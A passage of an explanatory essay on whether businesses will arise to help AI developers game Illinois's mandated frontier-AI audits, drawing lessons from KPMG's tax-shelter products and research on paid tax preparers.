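# Will an industry emerge to game mandated AI audits? Lessons from tax shelters

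## What is a mandated AI audit, and what would gaming one mean?

In an AI audit, someone outside the company that developed an AI system examines the system or the company against stated criteria and writes a report. Some companies buy audits voluntarily, but a mandated audit is required by law. Once such a law exists, other businesses can earn money by helping companies get through their audits. This help can improve a company's result with or without improving the conduct that lawmakers wanted to check.

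For decades, accountants, lawyers and banks have sold companies and wealthy people ways to reduce their tax, escape the notice of tax authorities, and survive an examination. Whether a similar business will grow up around AI audits became a practical question on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, called its requirement of annual independent audits the first in the nation. California and New York already regulate the same developers, and Illinois borrowed most of its definitions and thresholds from them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement is new, and Cooley (2026), another law firm, described it as a shift away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

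### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change to the model.

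The compute test may catch fewer models than lawmakers expected. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some at the frontier of capability, took no more than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest models exceeding the threshold. A developer with even one model above the threshold falls under the Act, but the safety framework that the auditor checks need only apply to models above it, so the audit could leave out most of the developer's products.

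Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping control. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. The legislature set no minimum standard for any of the ten. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, therefore describes the audits as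 a check on whether companies comply with their own standards.

Lawyers have read the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering compliance with the Act's obligations generally, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as covering compliance with the framework requirements. The Act's text supports a narrow reading because it refers to "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section contains the framework, the transparency reports that accompany new models, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about risk. The duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are elsewhere in the Act, so an auditor could find substantial compliance at a company that had violated both.

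The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. No state official approves the choice, and the Act creates no license or register of auditors. It does attach conditions:

- Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but may not make the payment or its size depend on the result.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety.
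- The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

Unlike financial auditors, auditors of frontier AI have no settled standards of this kind. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a Chicago Tribune column reprinted in the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, says the statute describes "a profession that does not exist".

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods, staff and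 conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", and much will depend on how the first auditors interpret them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them. Officials can request access to the report, but also only "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to receive a few.

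Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates this Act. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, but it would give the attorney general much of the evidence for one, which is one reason for a developer to want a clean report. The Act penalizes only developers, though an auditor who signs a careless report or an adviser who helps a client mislead the auditor might be penalized under other laws.

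The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The developer must retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may come well after January 2028.

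### Other audit duties

Illinois has the most direct audit duty for frontier developers, but other laws already require companies to undergo outside audits. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly independent audit, which includes how they assess and reduce the risks of their recommendation systems.

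The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a "high-risk" system goes on the market. In many cases the provider may do the check itself, which makes it a self-assessment and not an audit in the sense used above. In others, an outside body designated by a government does it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the postponed start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Like Illinois, the EU had enacted its requirement before the standards for assessing compliance were finished. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national assessment frameworks.

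Congress may replace the Illinois audit with a federal one, in which case the question of gaming would apply to the federal audit. A bipartisan House bill proposed in June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*).

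### Who stands between the company and the state

The auditee is the company under audit. The auditor examines it and signs the report. An adviser, who may be a lawyer, a consultant or a seller of compliance software, helps the auditee prepare. The regulator is the public body that receives the report and can act on it, which in Illinois means the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Auditors and advisers are both intermediaries, paid experts who stand between a regulated party and its regulator.

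In an ordinary tax examination, the examiner is a government employee and the paid experts work for the taxpayer. In an Illinois AI audit, a private firm does the examining, and the company being audited pays that firm. Gaming can therefore involve either the adviser who shapes what the auditor sees or the auditor who interprets it.

Advisers are already explaining the new law to the people who must obey it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) went out to clients two days after the signing. Such alerts are ordinary and useful, and nothing in them suggests gaming.

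### From preparation to fraud

A developer games an audit when it gets a favorable report without doing what the report is supposed to confirm. Much of this is legal, as is much tax avoidance. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has $2 billion in revenue and one model above the compute threshold. In its framework, Larkfield promises that outside experts will test every new frontier model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, and that staff will assess the risks before the company uses a model widely in-house.

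**Honest preparation.** In 2027 Larkfield hires an adviser to rehearse the audit. The adviser finds that staff skipped the in-house assessment twice. Larkfield does the missing assessments, puts one executive in charge, and changes its systems so that nobody can give a model wide internal access without a sign-off. The adviser also organizes the company's records for the auditor, which saves everyone time but doesn't make any model safer. All of this is legal, and the fixes are what a legislature hopes an audit will prompt.

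**Exploiting vague criteria.** A different adviser changes the wording of Larkfield's framework but not the company's habits. The promise that outside experts *will* test every model becomes a promise to consider outside testing where appropriate. The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches the use of third parties, and a weak approach meets that requirement. Larkfield publishes the change with a justification within 30 days, as it must. The next auditor truthfully reports that the company complied with its framework. Outside experts now test less, but Larkfield has broken no rule, provided that its public statements do not mislead anyone about the risk.

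A developer could also exploit the compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* points out that regulatory frameworks often leave out the computing that goes into synthetic data and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The Illinois definition mentions neither. Larkfield could use its large model to generate training text, train a strong successor on that text with 9 × 10^25 operations, and treat the successor as outside the framework. A court might disagree and count the operations that produced the text, but the Act has no general rule against structuring work to stay below the threshold. The drafters did anticipate that a company might split itself into smaller ones, and Larkfield cannot escape that way because affiliates' revenue counts together.

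Security restrictions are harder to classify. Larkfield may have good reason to forbid note-taking in a room full of trade secrets. If it does so to make the auditor miss things, it is arguably denying the access the Act guarantees, though an outsider would struggle to prove the motive.

**Choosing a lenient auditor.** Larkfield interviews several firms and asks each how it would interpret "substantially complied". One says a few skipped assessments would not trouble it, and Larkfield hires that firm. This is auditor shopping, which means choosing an auditor because one expects a favorable result. The Act permits it as long as the fee does not depend on the finding and neither firm has a financial interest in the other. Both sides know that next year's contract is also at stake, but the clause on conditional payment does not clearly cover an unspoken expectation of renewal. The Act also does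 not specify whether an auditor that sells Larkfield consulting has a forbidden "financial interest". Larkfield would break the law if it promised a bonus for a clean report. It would probably also break the law if it hired an audit mill, a firm that issues many favorable reports with little real examination, because the audit would fall short of the professional standards the Act demands.

**Fabricating evidence.** Larkfield's staff backdate the missing assessments, and an adviser supplies minutes for safety meetings that never took place. The auditor, who may be honest, relies on them. When Larkfield then publishes a claim that it followed its framework, it makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The Act forbids that, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover a company that forged the records. Prosecutors or investors might also have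 a case under general fraud law, which the Act does not change.

The cases in the middle of this scale are the hardest to classify. A company may narrow a promise because the old one was unworkable, or pick an auditor that interprets the requirements loosely because that firm also understands the technology best. The same act can be sensible at one company and evasive at another, which is a large part of why tax authorities found tax shelters so difficult to police.

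### What would count as an industry

A compliance-optimization industry consists of businesses that clients pay to get them through an audit at the least cost, whether or not the conduct under examination improves. It would have repeat sellers, which use the same method for many clients and so spread the cost of inventing it. It would also have standard products, such as a template framework with every strict commitment already softened, or a package of ready-made evidence in which the client changes only the name. Honest firms also have many clients and standard methods, so these two signs are weak without a third, a fee tied to passing. An adviser who earns more when the client passes has a direct interest in the result but none in how the client reached it.

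Illinois has banned such fees only for auditors. The Act does not forbid an adviser from charging Larkfield $200,000 to prepare for the audit and another $800,000 if the report comes back clean, or a software company from offering a refund after a bad report.

Growth in compliance spending would be weak evidence of gaming, since honest preparation costs money too. Pass rates would not settle the question either, because in each of the four situations the public could read the same conclusion, that Larkfield substantially complied. Telling the situations apart requires a second look, such as a backcheck, in which someone independently re-measures a sample of what an auditor has already reported, but the Act does not provide for backchecks.

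The market for gaming audits also depends on how many companies the rules cover. The federal bill would cover four named developers, and the Illinois thresholds are unlikely to cover many more. A firm with so few possible customers, each with its own lawyers and safety staff, would have little reason to standardize its product and would more likely sell tailored advice. New York City's rule on hiring tools and Europe's rules on high-risk systems apply to far more companies, many of them without AI specialists, so a cheap, ready-made way to pass would have more potential buyers there.

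## How did tax shelters become a mass-marketed product?

The firms that sold tax shelters in the late 1990s show what a mature compliance-optimization industry looks like. They had many clients, standard products, and fees that grew with the tax a client hoped to save. Much of what outsiders know about the industry comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a study of four shelters sold by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. The subcommittee's Democratic staff, then in the minority, wrote it after a bipartisan staff inquiry, and parts of it argue a case against KPMG. It is most useful for the internal emails, sales scripts and fee schedules it reproduces.

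An abusive tax shelter is a transaction with little purpose except to produce a tax benefit the law did not intend. The law professor Michael Graetz described one as a deal done by very smart people that would be "very stupid" without the tax considerations, and the Treasury Department's *The Problem of Corporate Tax Shelters* (1999) repeated his description.

### From advice to products

Traditionally, a client brought a question to a tax adviser, who answered it for a flat or hourly fee. In the 1990s, large firms began to first design a transaction that would cut tax for anyone with a certain kind of income, and then look for people who had that income. In its paper on corporate tax shelters, the Treasury Department explained that a promoter, meaning a firm that designs, markets or arranges a shelter for a fee, could earn much more from one idea by selling the same design repeatedly.

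Promoters protected that income through secrecy, and some made prospective buyers sign agreements that imposed million-dollar payments for revealing the idea. Secrecy kept rivals from copying the idea and delayed its discovery by the government. Each additional sale brought in another fee but made discovery more likely.

Many public companies were receptive to tax shelters because they had begun to treat their tax departments as profit centers, expected to keep the company's tax rate in line with its competitors' rates. They would pay heavily for help. In one litigated shelter, transaction costs came to $24.8 million, or 26.5 percent of the tax the company claimed to have saved. Congress passed nearly 30 narrow provisions in a few years to close individual shelters, but each one dealt only with a scheme that officials had already found.

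KPMG's senior tax staff told the Senate investigators that the firm decided in the late 1990s to put substantial resources into tax products, partly because other accounting firms were already doing well from them and partly because KPMG had earned a lot from one it sold to banks. In 1997 it set up a Tax Innovation Center to generate ideas. Its tax practice's revenue rose from $830 million in 1998 to $1.24 billion in 2001, and by 2003 it listed more than 500 "active tax products". Many may have been harmless. One senior KPMG professional described some as "relatively plain vanilla" and others as aggressive.

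The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations studied four products that KPMG sold to more than 350 people. KPMG earned over $124 million from them by its own figures, though other documents suggested that it earned more.

| Product | Period of sales | Buyers | KPMG's figure for its fees | Other evidence on fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 1996–1999 | 80 people | $17 million | none given |
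| OPIS | 1998–1999 | 111 people | $28 million | over $50 million |
| BLIPS | 1999–2000 | 186 people | $53 million | about $80 million |
| SC2 | 2000–2001 | 58 corporations | $26 million | over $30 million |

The first three created losses on paper that a client could use to offset real income. By June 2002 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had analyzed some of the returns and found $5.8 billion in claimed losses, including $4.4 billion from BLIPS. Documents for 169 of the BLIPS buyers recorded a $1.4 billion reduction in federal tax.

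These are few customers for a mass-marketed product. KPMG earned an average of about $285,000 from each BLIPS buyer and $450,000 from each SC2 buyer, so 58 sales were enough to put SC2 among its ten highest-earning tax products. This weakens the argument that an industry for gaming AI audits would need a large market. A standard product can be profitable with a few dozen wealthy customers, although Illinois may not have even that many developers to audit.

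### How BLIPS worked

BLIPS stands for Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure. The Senate investigators illustrated it with a client who has $20 million of income to shelter:

1. The client sets up a shell company and puts in $1.4 million, which is 7 percent of the loss the client wants.
2. A bank lends the company $50 million for seven years at 16 percent interest, about twice the market rate. In return for the high rate, the bank hands over another $20 million in cash, which the parties call a "loan premium".
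3. The company puts all $71.4 million into a partnership with two affiliates of Presidio, an investment firm founded by two former KPMG tax professionals. The affiliates add about $155,000 for a 10 percent share, and the partnership takes over the debt.
4. The partnership and the bank swap interest payments, so that the partnership in effect pays a market rate of about 8 percent on $70 million.
5. The partnership changes most of the money into euros, with a contract to change it back in 30 to 60 days, and makes some limited bets against other currencies.
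6. After 60 to 180 days the client's company leaves the partnership. The partnership repays the $50 million along with a "prepayment penalty" that covers the premium, so the bank has its $70 million back.
7. The client claims a tax loss of about $21.4 million.

The scheme depends on the premium. By agreeing to 16 percent instead of 8, the company promises to pay the bank an extra $4 million a year for seven years. At an 8 percent discount rate, those payments are worth about $21 million today, roughly the same as the $20 million premium the bank hands over. The company has simply borrowed $70 million at the market rate, but the paperwork lists only $50 million as principal.

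An owner's tax loss on an investment is the owner's "basis" (roughly what the investment cost) minus what the owner gets back. When a partnership takes over an owner's debt, the owner's basis falls by the amount of the debt. If the whole $70 million counts as debt, the client's basis is $1.4 million, which is also the largest possible tax loss. KPMG argued that only the $50 million of stated principal counted, which left a basis of $21.4 million in an interest worth very little. In expert testimony to the subcommittee, *Public Accountants and the Tax Shelter Industry*, Johnson (2003) said the theory required tax law to ignore liabilities that any market would recognize.

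The partners seem to have been aware of them. Presidio's affiliates paid $155,000 for a tenth of the partnership, which is the right price if the client's contribution was worth $1.4 million after debt. If the premium had really belonged to the client, a tenth would have cost over $2 million.

Very little of the money was ever at risk. The partnership had to keep cash or liquid securities worth 101 percent of the loan and premium, or about $70.8 million. It held $71.6 million, so it could lose only about $0.8 million before the bank could end the loan. The bank also controlled what the partnership could invest in. In May 2000 Presidio sent KPMG a breakdown of the costs of a typical deal, in which trading losses were 0.7 percent of the tax loss, which would be $140,000 for the client in the example.

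The chance of a profit was just as small. One KPMG reviewer calculated that the currency trades would have to earn 240 percent a year for the client to break even. But KPMG's own document estimated the tax benefit at 20 to 45 percent of the tax loss and the total cost at only 7 percent, even if the client lost the entire investment. The client in the example would spend $1.4 million to save between $4 million and $9 million in tax.

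KPMG also had reason to expect the IRS to win. Johnson cited a 1960 Treasury rule that allowed only genuine losses, and an October 1998 federal appeals court decision that rejected artificial losses from a similar shelter. KPMG first approved BLIPS seven months after that decision.

### From idea to tax return

KPMG developed its products much as a manufacturer would. Staff submitted ideas on a form, where they described how the client would save tax, who would buy the product, and what fee KPMG could expect. In 2001 the Tax Innovation Center set a goal of 150 new ideas. Promising ideas went to the firm's Washington office for a technical review, and then to a separate department that considered the risks to the firm.

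The BLIPS emails show how this review could fail even though the reviewers understood the problem. In February 1999 the head of KPMG's tax practice heard that approval would take about another month and called that "far too long". At a meeting nine days later, reviewers raised such serious objections that one of them, Mark Watson, thought most people left believing the product was dead. Two weeks later, two senior partners declared the hardest questions settled, and in late April Watson said he was comfortable with his part of the review.

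He withdrew his support within days, after learning at a meeting with Presidio that the chance of profit was "remote" and that the bank would have a veto over the investments. Larry DeLap, the head of the department responsible for risk, told the tax leadership that KPMG should not approve a product its own specialist opposed. The head of the Washington office replied that the IRS would clearly see BLIPS as a tax shelter, and asked whether KPMG was "being paid enough to offset the risks of potential litigation". He thought KPMG should charge a lot.

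Watson gave way on May 11, 1999, on condition that the participants sign additional statements of fact. He wrote that he didn't like the product and "would prefer not to be associated with it". DeLap approved BLIPS eight days later. He told investigators that he had at first refused to accept such weak support, and that Watson then endorsed the product more clearly by telephone. Watson did not remember the call. The doubters answered to superiors who wanted the product on the market quickly. Watson raised the same doubts again in July and August.

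The person who had steered a product through approval usually then led its sales campaign. KPMG set revenue goals for its tax groups, tracked each sales contact in a database, and sent its professionals emails such as "SELL, SELL, SELL!!" To sell SC2, staff searched the confidential information clients had given the firm to prepare their tax returns. KPMG also pitched products to companies whose accounts it audited.

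SC2 was the one product for which KPMG clearly used telemarketing. It was meant for owners of S corporations, whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income. An owner temporarily gave a tax-exempt organization 90 percent of the company's shares, in nonvoting form. On paper, 90 percent of the profits then went to the organization untaxed, but the company kept nearly all the cash. Two or three years later, the organization sold the shares back, and the owner had the money again. Two pension funds, one for firefighters and police in Los Angeles and one for firefighters in Austin, took part in 34 of the 58 deals. Both said KPMG had approached them "out of the blue".

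KPMG used callers in Fort Wayne, Indiana, to contact thousands of S corporations and find buyers. The firm first told investigators that telemarketing was against its policy, and a KPMG professional admitted the calls only after seeing documents about them. KPMG also wrote a telephone script for BLIPS but may never have used it. Written advice for the SC2 sales team suggested telling hesitant clients that places were running out, or that KPMG had withdrawn the product, to make them want it. As a last resort, the team could mention insurers that would cover the client's back taxes and penalties for a small premium.

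BLIPS also needed banks that could lend billions of dollars. Deutsche Bank provided credit lines of up to $2.8 billion and expected to earn over $30 million. A senior executive approved the deals on condition that the bank limit them to 25 customers and keep "a low profile". But the bank refused three times to state that a loan with such a large premium met industry standards, and KPMG settled for a statement that the loan met the bank's own standards. At UBS, which financed FLIP and OPIS, an anonymous insider wrote to management in February 1998 that the bank was selling illegal tax evasion. UBS stopped the trades for several months, then resumed them.

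The last step was to report the loss on a tax return without attracting attention. Some KPMG staff advised clients to run OPIS and BLIPS through a trust and combine the shelter losses with their other gains there, so that their own returns showed only one small net figure. Watson warned colleagues that such returns were misleading and perhaps false. Sales staff explained products on whiteboards and took back written materials after meetings. KPMG never registered any of its products with the IRS as tax shelters, and one partner had calculated that the fees from OPIS would far exceed the penalties for not registering it.

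### What an opinion letter bought

An opinion letter is a professional's written view of how likely a tax position is to survive a challenge. Each BLIPS buyer could expect one from KPMG and another from Brown & Wood, a New York law firm that later became part of Sidley Austin Brown & Wood. Both firms would write that the tax loss was "more likely than not" to survive, meaning it had a better than 50 percent chance.

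Buyers wanted the letters because they offered protection against penalties. A taxpayer who lost a dispute with the IRS owed the missing tax with interest, and US law normally added a 20 percent penalty if the shortfall was large. The IRS could waive the penalty for a taxpayer who had relied on expert advice in good faith. If the client in the BLIPS example pays $1.4 million to save $4 million and has no letter, the client comes out ahead on average, leaving interest aside, as long as the chance of being caught is below about 54 percent. A letter that removes the $800,000 penalty raises that threshold to 65 percent. Shelters were attractive even without a letter because the IRS examined so few of these deals closely.

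KPMG warned its SC2 sales team that the IRS might call the firm the promoter and its opinion letter biased, and suggested that worried clients pay an outside law firm for a second letter. A second opinion is supposed to come from someone with no stake in the deal, but for BLIPS, KPMG and the law firm exchanged drafts and compared them side by side "to make sure we each cover everything the other has". Many paragraphs in the two finished letters were nearly identical.

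The law firm then sent almost the same letter to each buyer, changing little more than the names, often without speaking to the person it was advising. It typically charged $50,000 a letter, and one internal fee list appears to set its share of a BLIPS deal at 0.3 percent of the client's tax loss, or $60,000 in the example. According to a 1997 KPMG email, the law firm would earn a fee whenever a salesperson used its name in selling FLIP. In court papers, the IRS alleged that the law firm had issued about 600 opinions on at least 13 products for KPMG and other promoters.

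The letters also depended on facts that KPMG had decided in advance. In them, KPMG stated that each BLIPS client had "independently reviewed" the economics and believed there was a reasonable chance of profit. KPMG wrote that statement without consulting the clients, and its own specialists knew that a profit was unlikely. Joseph Jacoboni, who bought FLIP, alleged in a court complaint that he refused for nearly two months to sign statements he did not understand. He alleged that KPMG would not change them or give him an opinion letter until he signed, which he did as his tax deadline approached. KPMG relied on statements it had written for the client to sign, so it was not deceived in the way an auditor would be by a developer's forged records.

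The fees gave everyone involved a reason to go ahead. BLIPS clients paid a single fee of 7 percent of the tax loss, and Presidio divided that fee among KPMG, the bank, the law firm and itself. More than 20 states banned accountants from charging fees that depended on the result, so for OPIS, KPMG told its staff to sign the contracts and do most of the work in states without such a ban.

### FLIP, OPIS, BLIPS and what came next

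The three loss-generating products were successive versions of one idea. The first, FLIP, which KPMG began selling in 1996, created a loss through a series of options and share trades with a foreign company. KPMG's specialists found weaknesses in it, including an option that no sensible investor would have bought at the price the client paid. After DeLap decided the firm should stop marketing FLIP, a KPMG professional and a former colleague at Presidio spent about six weeks redesigning it. They concluded that the new version needed more economic risk to satisfy the law.

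The resulting shelter, OPIS, went on sale in the fall of 1998. One KPMG specialist had already written a seven-page memo arguing that much of its business justification was "smoke and mirrors". By the end of the year, KPMG was developing BLIPS to replace OPIS. BLIPS was also designed to produce a large paper loss, but it used the loan premium to do so.

KPMG had two motives for replacing a product before the IRS identified it. DeLap told investigators that he sometimes stopped sales because a judge who saw many clients take the same steps might treat them as one prearranged transaction. Keeping the number of sales low also helped to hide the product. But KPMG did not keep to his limits. He at first authorized 50 sales of BLIPS, and KPMG made 186. He announced an end to BLIPS in the fall of 1999, but sales to people KPMG had already approached continued into 2000. He also gave in to pressure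 to let OPIS return.

The IRS did not identify FLIP and OPIS as potentially abusive until August 2001, after KPMG had stopped selling both. It acted faster on BLIPS, issuing a notice in August 2000, about a year after sales began. That notice also described the Short Option Strategy, the replacement KPMG was then selling, and KPMG stopped even the deals that clients had already agreed to buy. The group responsible had earned $16 million after ten reporting periods, against a goal of $38 million for the year. A notice that covered a whole family of transactions therefore hurt KPMG's business more than one aimed at a single retired product.

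The business continued anyway. In May 2001 the same group drafted a plan to stay out of loss generators "for an appropriate period of time" and forecast $27 million from six other products the following year. One was a new way to shelter gains, and KPMG had "almost finalized the rationale" for not registering it.

### KPMG's defense

KPMG denied that it was a tax shelter promoter. It said it gave clients individual advice, adapted each strategy to the client's circumstances, and sold only "tax solutions" that its specialists thought more likely than not to survive a challenge. The accounting profession required only about a one-in-three chance. By 2003 KPMG also said it had stopped marketing aggressive products to multiple clients.

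In KPMG's favor, the firm did have a review process, and its specialists argued at length and recorded their objections in writing. No court had ruled on BLIPS when the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its findings, and the IRS was still reviewing SC2. KPMG was also not unusual. Ernst & Young, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Deutsche Bank and Wachovia had all sold products that the subcommittee described as abusive or potentially abusive, and IRS data from October 2003 identified almost 300 firms that appeared to have promoted such schemes.

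The claim about individual advice is much harder to accept. The firm's standard letters, sales targets and lists of thousands of prospects show that it was selling a product. The stricter standard meant little when the firm's own specialists doubted that BLIPS met it. Congress and the Treasury also rejected the legal theory. As Johnson explained, Congress changed the rule for corporations in December 2000, the Treasury made a matching change for partnerships in June 2003, and both changes applied retroactively to October 1999. The Treasury's change disallowed the loss that BLIPS buyers had claimed.

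### Settlements and prosecutions

In August 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million. The Justice Department said the firm's shelters had generated at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax. Prosecutors postponed the criminal case on condition that KPMG changed its behavior, and a court dismissed the charge in 2007. The agreement banned KPMG from dealing in prepackaged tax products and restricted fees that did not depend on hours worked. The payment was more than three times what KPMG said it had earned from the four products. The business therefore lost money, but only because prosecutors had obtained an unusually detailed record of it.

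Sidley Austin, as the law firm was by then called, paid the IRS a $39.4 million penalty in 2007 and avoided prosecution. Jenkens & Gilchrist, a Texas law firm that had written opinions for other promoters' shelters, agreed to pay $76 million that year and closed. Deutsche Bank paid $553.6 million in 2010 to settle a criminal investigation into its part in shelters sold by several firms.

Prosecutors had less success against individuals. They charged 19 people, most of them former KPMG partners and employees. In 2007 the trial judge dismissed the charges against 13 of them because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees, which violated their right to a lawyer. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2008. At the trial that followed, a jury acquitted one former KPMG partner and convicted Raymond Ruble, the Brown & Wood lawyer behind the opinion letters, and the two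 founders of Presidio.

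## When do paid experts help clients comply, and when do they help them avoid the rules?

KPMG's specialists used their knowledge of tax law to create losses that existed only on paper, but most paid tax experts do more ordinary work. More than half of individual US taxpayers relied on a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Paid Preparers*. Economists have studied since the 1980s why some preparers make their clients' returns more accurate and others make them less accurate. Part of their answer should apply to the advisers who prepare AI developers for audits.

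### Clear rules and ambiguous rules

Klepper, Mazur and Nagin (1991) gave the best-known answer in *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance*, arguing that tax preparers enforce the law where it is clear and exploit it where it is ambiguous.

Suppose a landlord has collected $30,000 in rent and spent $10,000 on his building's roof. The rent is taxable, and no expert can argue otherwise. A preparer who left it out would give the landlord no protection and might face a penalty. The tax treatment of the roof is less clear. If the work was a repair, the landlord can deduct the whole cost this year, but if it was an improvement, he has to spread the deduction over many years. The answer depends on details, and a preparer can find the best argument for calling it a repair. If the IRS rejects that argument, the landlord can at least show that he had a reasonable basis for it.

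The model depends on this protection. *Expert Opinions and Taxpayer Compliance* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1989) summarizes an early version, in which a preparer can reduce the penalty for underreporting an ambiguous item. A preparer's help therefore makes aggressive claims cheaper, but only where the law is ambiguous. The model takes the IRS's behavior as fixed.

The supporting data came from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, in which IRS examiners audited randomly selected returns line by line. Researchers used published IRS rulings to rate how ambiguous the law was on each line, then compared returns from paid preparers with returns taxpayers prepared themselves. Preparers reduced noncompliance on clear lines and increased it on ambiguous ones. "Noncompliance" here means that an IRS examiner disagreed with the return. A court might have sided with the taxpayer on an ambiguous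 line, so some of the apparent exploitation may have been a fair reading of the law.

Two later analyses of the program's audits for tax year 1979 reached opposite conclusions about whether the most qualified preparers increase or reduce noncompliance. The economist Brian Erard estimated that moving from self-preparation to a certified public accountant (CPA) or attorney multiplied a taxpayer's noncompliance by about 4.5, while moving to another kind of preparer raised it by only 15 percent. *Tax Return Preparers and Tax Evasion* (Dubin, Kalsow and Udell, 1998) found that CPAs, attorneys and public accountants lowered evasion, after adjusting for differences among taxpayers and for the way they choose their preparers. The study's unadjusted figures seem to support Erard. These experts prepared 17 percent of returns, which accounted for 43 percent of the unreported tax, and their average return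 understated tax by $655, compared with $112 for a self-prepared one. But their clients also had much more business and investment income, which is easier to understate. The study used only averages for groups of taxpayers in 58 IRS districts, so I would not treat its result as decisive either.

In *The Role Tax Preparers Play in Taxpayer Compliance*, Leviner studied 3,457 audited returns from tax year 1999 that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Examiners changed the reported income on 49 percent of returns from CPAs and attorneys and 34 percent of self-prepared ones. Among people who ran their own businesses, whose returns Leviner treated as legally ambiguous, self-preparers had the higher rate, at 79 percent compared with 71 percent for CPAs and attorneys. The theory predicts the opposite. However, a sole proprietor who leaves out cash income breaks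 a clear rule that is hard to enforce, so these returns are a poor test of ambiguity.

Preparers also don't reliably enforce clear rules. Leviner reports that when GAO staff posed as customers at 19 outlets of tax-preparation chains, ten of the preparers failed to report side income, which is plainly taxable. Nearly all the returns contained errors, which produced unwarranted refunds of up to nearly $2,000 in five cases and cost the customer more than $1,500 in two others. Mistakes in both directions suggest incompetence more than strategy. Many preparers have little training. About 56 percent of the more than 684,000 registered with the IRS lack a recognized credential, according to Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers*.

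The pattern Klepper and colleagues found is therefore best read as a tendency among experts who know the law and have something to lose by breaking it. Advisers to frontier AI developers will probably fit that description. They will likely make sure that a client such as Larkfield, the invented developer introduced earlier, publishes its documents on time. But they will have much more freedom in judging what counts as an adequate risk assessment or a "material" deviation, because the Illinois legislature defined neither.

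### Following the letter of a rule

More precise rules would not necessarily solve the problem. The legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan coined the term "creative compliance" for arranging a client's affairs to satisfy the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its practical effect as possible. *Tax Advisors and Conflicted Citizens* (Regan 2014) illustrates this with a law that offers federally subsidized irrigation only to farms of fewer than 160 acres. Legislators meant to help small family farms, but a large agricultural company divides its land among separate companies, each small enough to qualify. If enough companies do this, the subsidy could help drive out family farms.

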